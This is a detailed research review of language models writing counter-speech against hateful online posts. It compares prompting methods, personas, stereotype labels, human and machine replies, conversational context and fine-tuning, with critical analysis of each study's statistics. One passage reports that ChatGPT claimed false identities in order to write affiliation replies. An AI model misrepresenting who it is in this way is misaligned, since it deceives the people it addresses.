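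Asking for a specific kind of reply sometimes raised toxicity, depending on the kind. Requests for questions raised it in all four models, and in Llama 3 it nearly doubled, from 0.16 to 0.30. Some of the measured increase may not reflect real toxicity. The question reply printed for Llama 3 asks the user three times, in slightly different words, what they have against British people or their accent, and once why they use derogatory terms, which is repetitive but hardly abusive. Requests for empathy lowered toxicity by 55% in LLaMA-2 and 38% in Llama 3 but raised it slightly in the other two models.

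Saha and colleagues' results for language quality are mixed, although they report that it fell in almost every case. Flan-T5's quality fell for all six kinds of reply, and Llama 3's fell by 18% for shaming, but DialoGPT's never fell. All four models scored between 5% and 77% higher on the counter-speech classifier when asked for empathy, contradiction or shaming.

#### Naming a kind without training

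*Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* tested prompts that named a strategy, without fine-tuning, by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 and Llama 3 answer offensive comments under news stories. When the prompt named no strategy, annotators labelled only 3% of GPT-4's replies as questions and 9% as humour or sarcasm. They did not label replies to prompts that named a strategy, so the study doesn't measure how often GPT-4 could write a joke when asked.

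For GPT-3.5, naming a strategy in the prompt raised diversity only from 0.66 to 0.67. Adding five human examples raised it to 0.79, so most of the extra variety came from the examples. The counter-speech score fell from 0.87 to 0.74 with the named strategy and to 0.53 with the examples. The classifier behind that score seems to favour ChatGPT's usual style, so part of the fall may mean only that the replies had become less like ordinary ChatGPT output.

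### Giving the model a role

Ngueajio and colleagues varied the persona in the prompt but did not specify a strategy. They gave each of three models a plain request, then asked it to write as an NGO professional, and then as a compassionate NGO professional.

Like Llama, GPT-4o mini and Command R7B wrote longer replies in these roles, even though both role prompts asked for a "concise" one. On MultiCONAN, GPT-4o mini's average rose from 72 words with the plain prompt to 89 and 101 with the two roles, and Command R7B's rose from 65 to 93 and 98. The role prompts also asked for a well-reasoned reply, which the plain prompt did not, and that request may account for some of the extra length. A word limit might have worked better than asking for a "concise" reply.

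The compassionate role produced the longest replies and also the most readable ones, followed by the plain request and then the ordinary NGO role. Ngueajio and colleagues describe an inverse relationship between length and readability, but their results for the compassionate role contradict that. Most of the replies still required college-level reading ability. Command R7B produced the most readable replies, although it was the smallest of the three models.

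Two classifiers measured tone. In each cell below, the first number is the share of MultiCONAN replies that Mistral 7B labelled positive, and the second is the share that a smaller model, DistilBERT, labelled very negative:

| Model | Plain request | NGO worker | Compassionate NGO worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% / 13% | 98% / 17% | 99% / 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% / 10% | 91% / 29% | 97% / 8% |
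| Command R7B | 82% / 30% | 89% / 48% | 96% / 16% |

For Command R7B as an NGO worker, the share of replies that one classifier labeled positive and the share that the other labeled very negative add up to 137%. At least 37% of the replies therefore got both labels, which can't both be right. DistilBERT may be reacting to words such as "hate" and "harmful", which are common in replies that condemn a post.

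For all three models, adding compassion to the NGO role raised the share of positive replies and cut the share of very negative ones by more than half. This is the fairest comparison in the study, because the two prompts are worded almost identically.

Compared with the plain request, the compassionate role also reduced the share of replies that a hate-speech classifier flagged, from 3.0% to 1.5% for GPT-4o mini and from 5.6% to 2.2% for Command R7B. Many of the flags were false alarms for replies that repeated the stereotype to reject it. But one printed reply from Command R7B is unfit to send because it praises gay people while calling them by the slur in the post. No people rated the replies, so the study does not show whether readers would find the compassionate ones sincere or just long.

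### Describing the stereotype

Bonaldi and colleagues found that a model with guardrails argued better when the prompt told it which stereotype to attack. *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, from September 2026, tests whether a fuller description of the stereotype helps. It uses 496 English posts and their translations into Spanish and Italian. Three native speakers per language labelled the posts for:

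- **Explicitness:** whether the post states the stereotype or only implies it.
- **Scope:** whether the post applies the claim to everyone in the group, to most of them, or to their supposed nature.
- **Trait:** what the post accuses the group of, from six options, such as being a criminal threat or an economic burden.

A fine-tuned model also drafted a short statement of each stereotype, such as "women shouldn't work", and two annotators corrected the drafts. The experiment then compared four zero-shot prompts, which contained the post alone, the post with the statement, the post with the labels, or the post with both.

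Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters wrote the replies. Native speakers rated the replies from the best model, Ministral, to 25 posts in each language. The table gives the average of six ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, then how many times a rater chose that version as the best of the four.

| Prompt contains | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | 3.89 / 6 votes | 3.57 / 3 votes | 3.82 / 2 votes |
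| Post and statement | 3.64 / 2 votes | 3.60 / 8 votes | 3.56 / 0 votes |
| Post and labels | 4.53 / 25 votes | 4.43 / 31 votes | 4.21 / 15 votes |
| Post, statement and labels | 4.63 / 42 votes | 4.34 / 33 votes | 4.68 / 58 votes |

The prompts with labels won 204 of the 225 votes. Adding only the statement did not help, and in English and Italian it slightly lowered the ratings. Bonaldi and colleagues' prompt told the model to focus on the stereotype, while the prompt here just supplied the statement alongside the post, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict theirs.

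The labels also made replies oppose the post more directly. Another classifier estimated the probability that each reply contradicted the post, and the average for Llama 3.1 8B in English rose from 0.15 with the post alone to 0.49 with all the added information. The pattern was similar in Spanish and Italian, and models built for those languages did no better than multilingual ones.

Length may explain part of the preference. One post complains that women object to discrimination at work even though the law allows them to have jobs. The English reply is about 50 words long when the prompt contains only the post, and well over 200 when it also includes the statement and labels. Two of the six ratings favor longer replies fairly directly, because "factuality" counts the specific facts in a reply and "cogency" takes account of the number of arguments. In English, factuality rose from 2.81 to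 4.39, but that doesn't mean the facts were correct.

The same example shows how the description can misdirect a reply. The short reply answers the complaint, pointing out that legal rights don't remove unequal pay and harassment. The long one mostly argues against the claims that women shouldn't work and that they drain the economy, which appear in the statement and the trait label but not in the post. In another case, the prompt labelled an insult about abortion as "universal" and as a "moral and criminal threat", and the reply objected to a "universal" claim that such women are immoral or criminal. A wrong label would probably produce a fluent rebuttal of a claim that nobody had made.

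One obstacle to using this method is that people supplied the labels, and the study doesn't test whether a model could label new posts reliably. Another is that the prompts added explicitness, scope and trait together, so the results don't show which of them helped. If most of the benefit came from the trait, a charity worker could choose it from six options and skip the other labels.

### What the prompt controls

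A prompt can clearly change the opening of a reply, its tone and the claim it argues against. It can also make the reply more factual in style and longer, though the extra length is often unintended. The evidence for tone is reasonably good, since two otherwise inconsistent classifiers agree on the effect of asking for compassion.

It is less certain that a prompt can control the kind of reply. ChatGPT could produce affiliation about half the time, but it claimed false identities to do so. Fine-tuned models could write questions and warnings, but no experiment here shows a chat model reliably doing so from an instruction alone. Humour failed in both settings, and the scores for hypocrisy are too unreliable to show whether it worked. No experiment here has shown that any of these prompts makes replies true.

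The experiments that asked for specific kinds of reply used GPT-3.5 and small fine-tuned models, and the strongest models of late 2026 might well do better. A fair test would prompt one of them for each kind of reply and have people label the results without knowing which kind the prompt requested.

Even if the prompt fully controlled the kind of reply, the charity worker would still have to choose which kind to use. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) notes that researchers still know little about which kinds work best under which conditions. Field experiments have tried a few kinds on real users, including empathy, humour and warnings of consequences.

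## How do generated replies differ from those people write?

When a prompt doesn't specify a kind of reply, the model's training largely determines how it answers. Studies have found that such replies are longer, more polite and more similar to one another than human ones, and those findings have held up fairly well. The evidence that models appeal to emotion while people appeal to reason is much weaker. The results also depend on who wrote the human replies, since charity staff, paid crowd workers and angry Twitter users write very differently.

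### Reason, emotion and credibility

Alyahya and Aldayel sorted replies by persuasion mode, the main appeal that a reply makes. They used the three modes in Aristotle's account of rhetoric. These invented examples all answer the post about Britain not needing migrant doctors:

- **Reason** offers logic, examples or evidence: "A large share of our doctors trained abroad, and there aren't enough British graduates to replace them."
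- **Emotion** works on the reader's feelings: "Imagine reading this after a night spent saving someone's life."
- **Credibility** rests on who is speaking, usually through personal experience: "I've run a ward for ten years, and we couldn't open without migrant staff."

The multi-turn set was half of the dialogues in DialoCONAN, with 4,305 counter-speech turns. The single-turn set came from ContextCounter and had 922 replies that Twitter users had posted. Alyahya and Aldayel grouped the posts into three topics. Racism covered migrants and people of colour, sexism covered women and LGBT+ people, and religious bigotry covered Muslims and Jews.

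Two hired annotators labelled every human turn, and one of the researchers settled their disagreements. The annotators agreed about 70% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.47 (moderate agreement) if they used the labels in roughly the proportions found in the human replies. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 13B Chat then answered each hateful message, with prompts that did not ask for any particular appeal. The table shows the share of replies that appealed to reason.

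| Dataset | People | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-2 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn (DialoCONAN) | 45% | 31% | 21% |
| Single-turn (ContextCounter) | 51% | 33% | 19% |

Few replies appealed to credibility (8% of human replies and 5% of generated ones), so most of the other replies appealed to emotion. Human and generated replies differed in statistical tests for all three topics, in both datasets and with both models. The weakest result was for LLaMA-2's replies to racist tweets (p = 0.007).

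Alyahya and Aldayel conclude that machines persuade with emotion and people with reason, but their figures support the claim about machines better than the one about people. In the multi-turn set, the figures for human replies were 45% for reason and 8% for credibility, which leaves about 47% for emotion, roughly the same as for reason.

The topic also mattered. Reason was more common in replies about racism than in those about sexism or religion, perhaps because posts about migration often make claims about jobs or crime that can be answered with figures. Credibility was more common for sexism and religion, in both human and generated replies. In the dialogues about religion, it often took the form of a personal story told in the first person. Alyahya and Aldayel also used Riveter, a program that scores how powerful a text makes each person or thing seem. In reasoned replies to racism in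 the multi-turn set, "immigration" and "statistics" scored high. In emotional replies, "you" scored highest, which they connect with attempts to shame the person who posted the hate.

### How reliable are the labels?

People labelled the human-written replies. Alyahya and Aldayel trained BERT, an older language model often used to sort text, on those labels and used it to label the generated replies. Its macro F1, the unweighted average of its F1 scores for the labels, was 0.50.

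The classifier's average F1 of 0.50 may understate how often it is right. A classifier that scored 0.75 for reason, 0.75 for emotion and 0 for the rare credibility label would average 0.50 but still label most replies correctly. One of the researchers checked the labels on 50 generated replies for each topic, model and dataset, 600 in all. The error rate for GPT-3.5's replies was 19% in the multi-turn set and 22% in the single-turn set, compared with 12% and 16% for LLaMA-2's.

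Errors of that size could erase the gap for GPT-3.5 but not for LLaMA-2. If every mislabeled reply actually appealed to reason, LLaMA-2's share would rise to 33% in the multi-turn set and 35% in the single-turn set, still well below the human figures. GPT-3.5's would rise to 50% and 55%, slightly above them. The errors are unlikely to all run in one direction, but a moderate imbalance would shrink GPT-3.5's gap considerably.

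The error rates are uncertain because they come from one researcher reviewing labels the classifier had already assigned, and it is easy to accept a doubtful label that one would not have chosen. The two checks also give conflicting results about where the classifier is less accurate. Its F1 score was highest for racism (0.59) and much lower for religion (0.44), yet among GPT-3.5's multi-turn replies the researcher found error rates of 22% for racism and only 12% for religion.

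A third check adds almost nothing. The classifier labelled the rest of DialoCONAN, and Alyahya and Aldayel gave those labels to other models to help them tell hate speech from counter-speech. The models did well, but about as well without the labels. BERT scored 0.95 either way, so the classifier would probably have passed this test even if its labels were worthless.

The labelling scheme may also suit human replies better than generated ones, because each reply gets a single label. A reply that opens with sympathy and then gives two statistics, for example, can be labelled for only one of these approaches. *I understand your perspective* (2026) compared human counter-arguments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, with ones written by GPT-3.5, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. It looked for signs of social dimensions, such as trust, in each comment. Most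 human comments relied on one dimension, while some generated comments contained as many as six. Nearly all the generated comments expressed trust, often by opening with the phrase in the study's title. Among human comments that had changed somebody's mind, trust was the second rarest dimension.

### Who were the people?

Many of the "human" replies in DialoCONAN, the multi-turn set, began as machine output, because experts wrote only 7% of its dialogues. When Bonaldi and colleagues joined pairs from MultiCONAN, which is mostly edited GPT-2 output, they advised editors to change only the hateful messages because they considered the replies finished. In the paraphrasing round, software reworded only the replies, and editors then corrected its output. The multi-turn comparison therefore partly compares GPT-3.5 with edited text from older models.

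That may be one reason why the gap is smaller in the multi-turn set. Another may be that LLaMA-2's training data included the replies. Alyahya and Aldayel raise this possibility because a version of LLaMA-2 that they fine-tuned to recognise counter-speech did far better on DialoCONAN than on the tweets.

The single-turn set is better evidence about the replies people write, although it is smaller and not a representative sample. Albanyan and colleagues built ContextCounter to study responses to counter-speech, so they kept only tweets that had received at least one response. This excludes unanswered tweets, in which people might well argue differently.

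In the multi-turn condition, the published prompts give the model one hateful message at a time, without the earlier turns, so they don't test how it handles a conversation. Most counter-speech systems work in much the same way, according to *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*. The two conditions therefore differ in their data but not in the model's task. Alyahya and Aldayel suggest that people reason more in public because they want to appear knowledgeable, but the difference between 51% and 45% could instead reflect who wrote the replies, since the public ones came from ordinary Twitter users and the others from invented dialogues.

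### Do reasoned replies win more support?

Alyahya and Aldayel used the responses in ContextCounter to examine how other users reacted to each kind of appeal. They report that appeals to reason tend to get more support, because 50.4% of the supportive responses were to reasoned counter-speech.

This figure is almost exactly what one would expect if reason made no difference to support. Reasoned replies made up 51% of the counter-speech, so they would have received about 51% of the support if users had given it at random.

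Emotional counter-speech received 37.7% of the supportive responses and 40.7% of the opposing ones. If the three shares of support add up to 100%, credibility received the remaining 11.9%, about one and a half times its 8% share of human replies. On these figures, personal experience did better than reason or emotion. But 8% of 922 tweets is only about 74, so this is at most a reason to test the result again with more data.

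Some of the other figures are inconsistent. Alyahya and Aldayel put the share of opposing responses at about 56% in one place and 59% in another. They also give a figure of 74% for opposition in the sentence about reason. It can't be the share of opposing responses that went to reasoned counter-speech, because adding emotion's 40.7% would bring the total to over 100%, or the share of responses to reasoned counter-speech that were hostile, if 50.4% of them were supportive. An earlier version of the paper words the sentence differently but doesn't explain the number either.

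Albanyan and colleagues found that 51% of the 2,621 responses in their full collection disagreed with the counter-speech. Of those, 40% supported the original hateful tweet and 24% attacked the person who wrote the counter-speech. Longer counter-speech drew fewer personal attacks, and people who agreed with it were more likely to add their own arguments. Counter-speech with more question marks also drew fewer attacks but more support for the hateful tweet. These are correlations, and people who write long counter-speech may differ from other users in many ways.

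Likes are another possible measure of support, but counter-speech gets few of them. *Dialogues of Dissent* (2025), which sorts tweets by theme and type of appeal, reports that hateful tweets received significantly more likes than the tweets opposing them. When a tweet called for action against a group, replies that addressed the speaker averaged 0.71 likes. With numbers that low, researchers would need a great many tweets to show that one kind of appeal was more popular than another.

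### Specific and general rebuttals

Two replies can both appeal to reason even if only one answers the claim in the post. Mun, Vianna and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Denouncing Hate*, examined this difference by treating a stereotype as a short general statement that links a group to a quality. "Women are shallow" is one of their examples. They defined six ways to attack such a statement, illustrated here with shortened versions of their replies:

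| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Alternate group | "Plenty of men are shallow too." |
| Alternate quality | "Many women are thoughtful and complex." |
| Counterexample | "What about women philosophers and scientists?" |
| External factors | "Centuries of sexism have kept this idea alive." |
| Broadening | "Women vary as much as everyone else does." |
| General denouncing | "That's a hurtful generalisation." |

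Of the six strategies, only denouncing could answer almost any hateful post unchanged. To find out which strategies people find convincing, Mun and colleagues wrote a reply of each type to each of ten stereotypes and asked crowd workers to pick the best two. Broadening was the most common first choice, and denouncing the least common. Counting first and second choices together, workers picked alternate qualities most often. The workers were acting as content moderators, so their choices don't show what would convince someone who believed the stereotype.

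The team then asked GPT-4 and Alpaca, a small instruction-tuned model from Stanford, to respond to hateful posts without telling them which strategy to use. They compared the results with existing replies from MultiCONAN and from ChangeMyView, where users mark a comment that has changed their view. GPT-4 labelled the strategies in all the replies, and one reply could contain several.

| Replies | Contain denouncing | Contain a counterexample |
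|---|---|---|
| Persuasive human comments on ChangeMyView | 33% | 44% |
| GPT-4 on the same forum's posts | 56% | 32% |
| Alpaca on the same forum's posts | 32% | 11% |
| MultiCONAN replies | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4 on MultiCONAN posts | 97% | over 13% |

Mun and colleagues conclude that people answer the stereotype with specific points, while machines rely more on general denouncing. The ChangeMyView results support this for GPT-4, but Alpaca denounced posts no more often than people did. In the MultiCONAN results, however, GPT-4 used every strategy, including counterexamples, more often than the existing replies did. It averaged 4.24 strategies per reply, compared with 1.87, and condemned the post nearly every time.

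Whether GPT-4's replies seem vague therefore depends on which replies serve as the human standard. The persuasive ChangeMyView comments are long, and the forum's users had marked them as having changed someone's mind. The MultiCONAN replies are short and mostly machine-drafted.

GPT-4's labels are least reliable for denouncing, the strategy that matters most to the conclusion. On 200 replies that the researchers had labelled themselves, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.73 for counterexamples and 0.46 for denouncing, where always answering "no" would have scored 0.44. The jump from 48% to 97% is too large to dismiss, but the smaller differences in denouncing are less certain.

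One exchange from ChangeMyView suggests another reason for the gap in counterexamples, which is that people can draw on their own lives. A user claims that gay men are incapable of committed relationships and estimates that 98% prefer casual sex. One person replies that his two close gay friends are both in long monogamous relationships. Another says that he is gay and has been with his partner for 17 years. GPT-4's reply warns against generalising and calls for respect, though it also points out that no data supports the 98% figure.

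The two men use credibility as well as counterexamples. Mun and colleagues noticed that many human counterexamples came from first-hand experience. A model can't honestly supply such evidence, but it could mention public figures or survey results if it had reliable ones.

Adding detail to the prompt can reduce this vagueness. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* found that raters scored Ministral's replies as more specific when the prompt included labels for the stereotype. Average scores rose in all three languages, by 0.3 to 1.3 points on a five-point scale. With only the post in the prompt, the average in one language was already 4.31, so this 2026 model was not always vague.

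### Can people tell which replies a machine wrote?

Song and colleagues mixed human and generated replies and tested whether a classifier and two doctoral students could separate them. About half of the human replies came from Reddit users who had posted them unprompted. The other half came from the crowd workers whom Qian and colleagues had paid. LLaMA-2 7B Chat produced the generated replies in four ways:

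| Method | Classifier, F1 | People, F1 | Specificity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply from a prompt | 0.99 | 0.96 | About 3 |
| Best of ten prompted replies | 0.99 | 0.96 | About 3 |
| Fine-tuning on counter-speech | 0.86 | 0.55 | Mostly 3 to 4 |
| Reinforcement learning for civil conversation | 1.00 | 0.94 | Median 1.5 |

The prompted replies were easy to spot. They tended to be long and used stock phrases such as "It's understandable that", even though the prompt had asked for Reddit style. One person posted that they wouldn't help a certain feminist if she were on fire. The generated reply objected to ignoring the well-being of people with different political views and suggested empathy and constructive dialogue, but barely acknowledged the abuse of the woman herself.

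The classifier's near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because it was trained and tested on replies from the same model and prompt. It only had to recognise one model's style, and replies from a different model or a prompt asking for one short sentence might have been harder to catch. The students' scores are better evidence, since people can notice that a reply sounds like a press release without seeing thousands of examples first.

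For the fine-tuned replies, the students' accuracy was close to chance. Yet they agreed with each other 94% of the time, so they were mostly making the same mistakes. The human replies caused some of the confusion, because crowd workers had written formulaic lines that sounded machine-generated, such as "Use of such language or words is not acceptable".

Fine-tuning also had an advantage in this test, because its training data included the same kind of crowd-written replies that made up half of the human set. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on different collections, replies from the model trained on Reddit were the hardest for the classifier to detect, with an F1 of 0.87. Replies from the model trained on CONAN, a collection written by charity staff, were much easier to detect, with an F1 of 0.97. Evidently, a model can imitate how one group writes and still be easy to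 distinguish from people in another group.

#### Politeness and specificity

The generated replies were more polite, but the average difference was small. On a scale from 0 to 7, a politeness classifier gave human replies a mean score of 2.14 and generated ones 2.37. The gap was larger near the top of the scale, where 20% of generated replies scored 6, compared with 12% of human ones. The students also rated the generated replies more polite, with those from reinforcement learning highest and those from Reddit users lowest.

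The model rewarded for civil conversation was the most polite and the least specific. It repeatedly encouraged users to "strive for inclusivity, empathy, and respect for all people". Training may have favoured such advice because it is hard to object to, but the advice doesn't address specific claims.

Prompted replies were less specific than those of Reddit users, whose scores ranged from 1 to 5 with many 4s and 5s. They were more specific than those of crowd workers paid to write dozens of replies, whose median score was only 2.5. Song and colleagues describe generated counter-speech as less specific than human counter-speech, but their results support this only for the Reddit users.

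In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026), raters judged the version edited by a person more natural 63% of the time, compared with 36% for the model's own text. Agreement between raters was low, with a kappa of 0.21, so the preference holds overall but not reliably for any one reply.

### Emotional words and emotional appeals

Song and colleagues also counted words, and their results seem at first to contradict those of Alyahya and Aldayel. Human replies contained more words of hatred, excitement and negative feeling, while prompted replies contained more positive words and more words expressing certainty.

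The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Alyahya and Aldayel labelled the feelings a reply tries to arouse in its reader, while Song and colleagues counted the feelings it expresses. A furious Twitter user may cite a statistic, which counts as an appeal to reason despite the anger. A chat model may calmly ask the reader to consider how hurtful the post is, which counts as an appeal to emotion. Together, the studies suggest that early chat models often appealed to sympathy in a mild and positive tone, while people were angrier and, at least on Twitter, used reasoned argument more.

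Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of persuasion modes with newer models, so the closest evidence comes from studies that measure other qualities. In *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, GPT-4's replies to offensive comments under news stories were more than twice as long as the human ones, and annotators judged only 4.84% of them not to be counter-speech. Across the models in that study, generated replies were less varied than human ones but scored higher for argument and lower for toxicity. When evaluators imagined that they had posted the offensive comments themselves, 77.4% said the generated reply would convince them more easily. This result is evidence against the idea that chat models argue less persuasively than people, although people who don't hold a view may be poor judges of what would change it.

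*Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) compares drafts that people wrote with the versions they submitted after an AI system had rewritten them. The drafts resembled those of a separate group who had no AI help. The rewritten versions were longer and more complex, and contained more analysis and information. These results don't fit the view that AI replaces argument with emotion, although people in this experiment had already decided what to say before the AI system rewrote their drafts.

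## Do replies improve when the model sees the conversation?

Suppose somebody answers the post about migrant doctors with staffing figures, and its author replies, "And who let that happen?" A prompt containing only that reply doesn't show what "that" refers to. Including the earlier messages gives the model a chance of writing a sensible answer. In the largest experiment on this, raters slightly preferred some of the replies that LLaMA-2 wrote with extra context, but they marked down the fine-tuned versions. There is much less evidence on how models handle a long exchange with someone who keeps replying.

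### Three tasks with one name

Researchers use "multi-turn" for three different tasks:

- **Isolated replies:** The messages come from a longer dialogue, but the model gets them one at a time and answers each as if nothing had come before it. Alyahya and Aldayel's multi-turn comparison worked this way.
- **Replies in context:** The prompt contains earlier messages as well, and the model writes the next one. Nobody responds to it.
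- **Sustained dialogue:** The model replies, an opponent answers back, and the exchange goes on. The opponent may be a person or another model.

A model that does well at one of these tasks won't necessarily do well at the others. A model writing isolated replies may repeat a point from two messages earlier because it has no record of making it. Putting the earlier messages in the prompt solves this. But sustained dialogue is the only one of these tasks in which the model has to deal with the results of its own replies, such as an opponent asking where a figure came from.

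### Adding the thread and the author's history

In *Contextualized Counterspeech*, Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues (2025) tested replies in context with an instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 13B. In a longer paper from July 2026, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, the team analysed the same human ratings in more depth and tried to explain them. They added no new raters, so the two papers count as one experiment.

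The comments came from five Reddit forums about US politics. Cima and colleagues kept 128 that Google's Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored at 0.5 or higher for toxicity. The prompt told the model that it was a forum moderator and asked for a brief, respectful reply. Some versions of the prompt added one or more kinds of context:

- **Thread:** up to two messages that came just before the comment.
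- **History:** ten earlier posts by the same author, from anywhere on Reddit.
- **Summary:** a short description of the author's writing style and interests, which LLaMA-2 wrote from twenty earlier posts.

The team also fine-tuned the model on different combinations of three datasets: 500 pairs from MultiCONAN, 2,974 pairs from the Reddit set of Qian and colleagues, and about 7,500 ordinary comments and replies from the five political forums. Altogether they tried 36 configurations, generating replies to all 128 comments with each.

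That made 4,608 replies, too many for people to rate. Cima and colleagues therefore ranked the configurations with automatic measures and picked the best and worst from each of three groups: those adapted to the forum or thread, those personalised to the author, and those that did both. They added the plain model, which saw only the comment, and took 20 typical replies from each of the seven configurations.

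Crowd workers rated these 140 replies from 1 to 5, following a preregistered plan. One group of 2,444 people saw only the comment and the reply. Another 2,353 also saw the name of the forum, the previous message and a summary of the author.

In the group without context, the model with both thread and history scored significantly higher than the plain model on whether the reply was suitable as counter-speech and whether it would persuade the author to return to the conversation civilly. Its higher scores for relevance, truthfulness and steering the wider conversation back to civility were not statistically significant. Among people who used social media "very often", the model with both thread and history scored significantly higher on both persuasion questions.

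The group with context rated the model with only the thread significantly better than the plain one at persuading the author. It also found the replies based on thread and history much better tailored to the situation, but most of their other advantages were not significant. Both groups favoured extra context, but not the same kind. The value of the history by itself is unknown, because nobody rated an untrained model that had the history without the thread.

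The printed replies also make the preference look modest. To the comment "Ahh ya sorry! Forgot about that idiot haha," the model that saw the thread replied that the commenter might have forgotten about Saskatchewan, but should not use derogatory language about the people who live there. It could only have got Saskatchewan from the earlier messages. But "that idiot" sounds like one particular person, so the model may have misread the thread. In another example, the model that saw the thread and the commenter's ten posts answered an attack on the Christian god by asking the commenter to respect all beliefs and inviting constructive dialogue. It could have written that without seeing any of the posts.

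### Why the fine-tuned versions did worse

Both groups of raters judged the four fine-tuned versions worse than the plain model on almost every question. The exception was artificiality, where some of the fine-tuned versions seemed more human.

To find out what had gone wrong, the 2026 paper checks all 128 replies from each version for signs of moderation. It calls a reply "unframed" if it doesn't tell the commenter what to do, appeal to a norm such as respect, or open with a command. A reply is "degenerate" if it is shorter than ten tokens, breaks off, or copies a long string of words from the comment.

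| Fine-tuning | Context in the prompt | Unframed | Degenerate | Toxic | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 56 |
| None | Thread | 0% | 0% | 0% | 59 |
| None | Thread and history | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 74 |
| MultiCONAN, political forums | None | 80.5% | 26.6% | 13.3% | 19 |
| Qian and colleagues' set | History | 35.9% | 27.3% | 5.5% | 12 |
| MultiCONAN, Qian and colleagues' set | History | 65.6% | 19.5% | 3.1% | 14 |
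| MultiCONAN, political forums | Thread and history | 90.6% | 40.6% | 8.6% | 17 |

The most useful comparison is between the two versions that had both thread and history, because their inputs were identical and only the weights differed. Every reply from the version without fine-tuning addressed the author's conduct in some way, but 116 of the fine-tuned version's 128 replies did not. For example, the fine-tuned model answered a comment on a political slogan about a "red tide" with "I think it's more about the color than anything else." That might pass as chat between two users, but it doesn't challenge anyone.

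The untrained model never failed on the same prompts, so the problem was not that the prompt held too much information for the model to combine.

The toxicity more likely came from the training data than from the model imitating the abusive style of the author's posts. Of the training pairs from the political forums, 19% were themselves over the toxicity threshold, compared with 5% in MultiCONAN. The results don't fit imitation, because among versions fine-tuned on those forums, 7.6% of replies were toxic when the prompt contained the author's history and 9.9% when it did not.

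The team accepts the explanation that fine-tuning taught the model to write a different kind of text. MultiCONAN's replies argue against a message without addressing the person who wrote it. After training on MultiCONAN alone, 82.8% of the model's replies were unframed. Training on the political forums gave the model the habits of ordinary conversation, along with some of its abuse. The dataset from Qian and colleagues, in which crowd workers often told users to stop, had no significant effect on framing.

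This explains the missing signs of moderation well, but the low ratings less well. The reply from the start of this report about immigrants staffing the National Health Service would also be unframed by this test, because it gives no instruction, cites no norm and doesn't open with a command. Unframed replies can be good counter-speech, but they were a poor match for this experiment, where the task was to write a moderator's reply and raters were told that counter-speech aims to encourage respectful communication. Many of the comments were also obscene or insulting and made no claim to rebut.

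The fine-tuned replies had other faults that could explain their scores. Up to two-fifths were degenerate, and on average they were about a quarter as long as the others. The 2026 paper reports that 82% of fine-tuned replies with at least 30 tokens were still unframed, so replies weren't counted as unframed just because they were short. But raters may still have simply preferred longer replies.

Across the seven versions, average suitability ratings rose with the use of commands (a rank correlation of 0.93). Within each version, this correlation and similar ones were weak, at under 0.20. A moderator's style may therefore explain which versions did well, but it doesn't help to pick the better of two replies from the same model.

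The experiment is also poor evidence against fine-tuning in general. Song and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA-2 on counter-speech and got more specific replies than prompting did. The safer conclusion is that context is easier to add through the prompt, where it can't damage what the model already does well.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

Agreement between raters was close to chance, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.004. Two people gave the same reply the same score 29% of the time, compared with 20% if they had picked at random from five options. One person's rating hardly helped to predict another's, though averages over thousands of people can still reveal a small difference. Either people want very different things from counter-speech, or many of the workers paid little attention despite the control questions.

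The experiment is also smaller than the number of raters suggests, because each version was represented by just 20 replies. The statistical tests don't fully account for the variation between replies, so a few unusually good ones might have produced the advantage of thread and history. Reducing that risk would require more replies rather than more raters.

The workers were also judging how a stranger would react, since nobody showed the replies to the people who had written the comments. The comments were toxic by the classifier's standard, which covers swearing at a politician as well as attacks on a group. Replies to attacks on someone's identity, the category closest to hate speech, got the highest ratings for persuasion, but the differences between categories were not significant.

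#### When the metrics and the raters disagree

The automatic measures had ranked the model with thread and history worst in its group and the model with only the thread worst in another, but raters preferred these two models. Across all seven versions, the automatic ranking had a correlation of −0.05 with the ranking by raters who saw no context and −0.43 with the ranking by raters who saw it.

These are Kendall correlations, which compare how two rankings order each pair of versions. Seven versions make 21 pairs. Assuming no ties, −0.05 means the measures and the raters put 10 pairs in the same order and 11 in opposite orders, and −0.43 means 6 in the same order and 15 in opposite orders. The two groups of raters agreed on 17 pairs, a correlation of 0.62.

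About one random ordering in eight would give a correlation of −0.43 or lower, so the result is better evidence that the measures were useless here than that they pointed the wrong way. The evidence that they pointed the wrong way is a little stronger when BERTScore replaces ROUGE, because the correlation with the second group then falls to −0.71.

The definitions of the measures partly explain this. "Adaptation" measured how much a reply's wording differed from the plain model's reply to the same comment, so a nonsensical reply would score high. "Diversity" scores rose with variation between replies, although raters seemed happy with stock phrases, since 90% of the untrained model's replies contained at least one phrase typical of moderators. The fine-tuned versions also scored high on reading ease because their sentences were short.

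A second model, Qwen3 8B, was tested in the 36 configurations for the 2026 paper. But its replies were scored only with automatic measures, so it isn't known whether people would prefer the replies it writes with context.

### The privacy cost of personal history

To base a reply on someone's history, a system must collect what they have written elsewhere. Cima and colleagues took each commenter's posts from all over Reddit, including forums unrelated to politics. Ten such posts could easily mention an illness, a divorce or a home town. The prompt for writing summaries included a rule against inferring age, gender or other personal information, but the prompt with the raw posts did not. In the rating experiment, more than 2,000 strangers read summaries of the commenters' writing style and interests.

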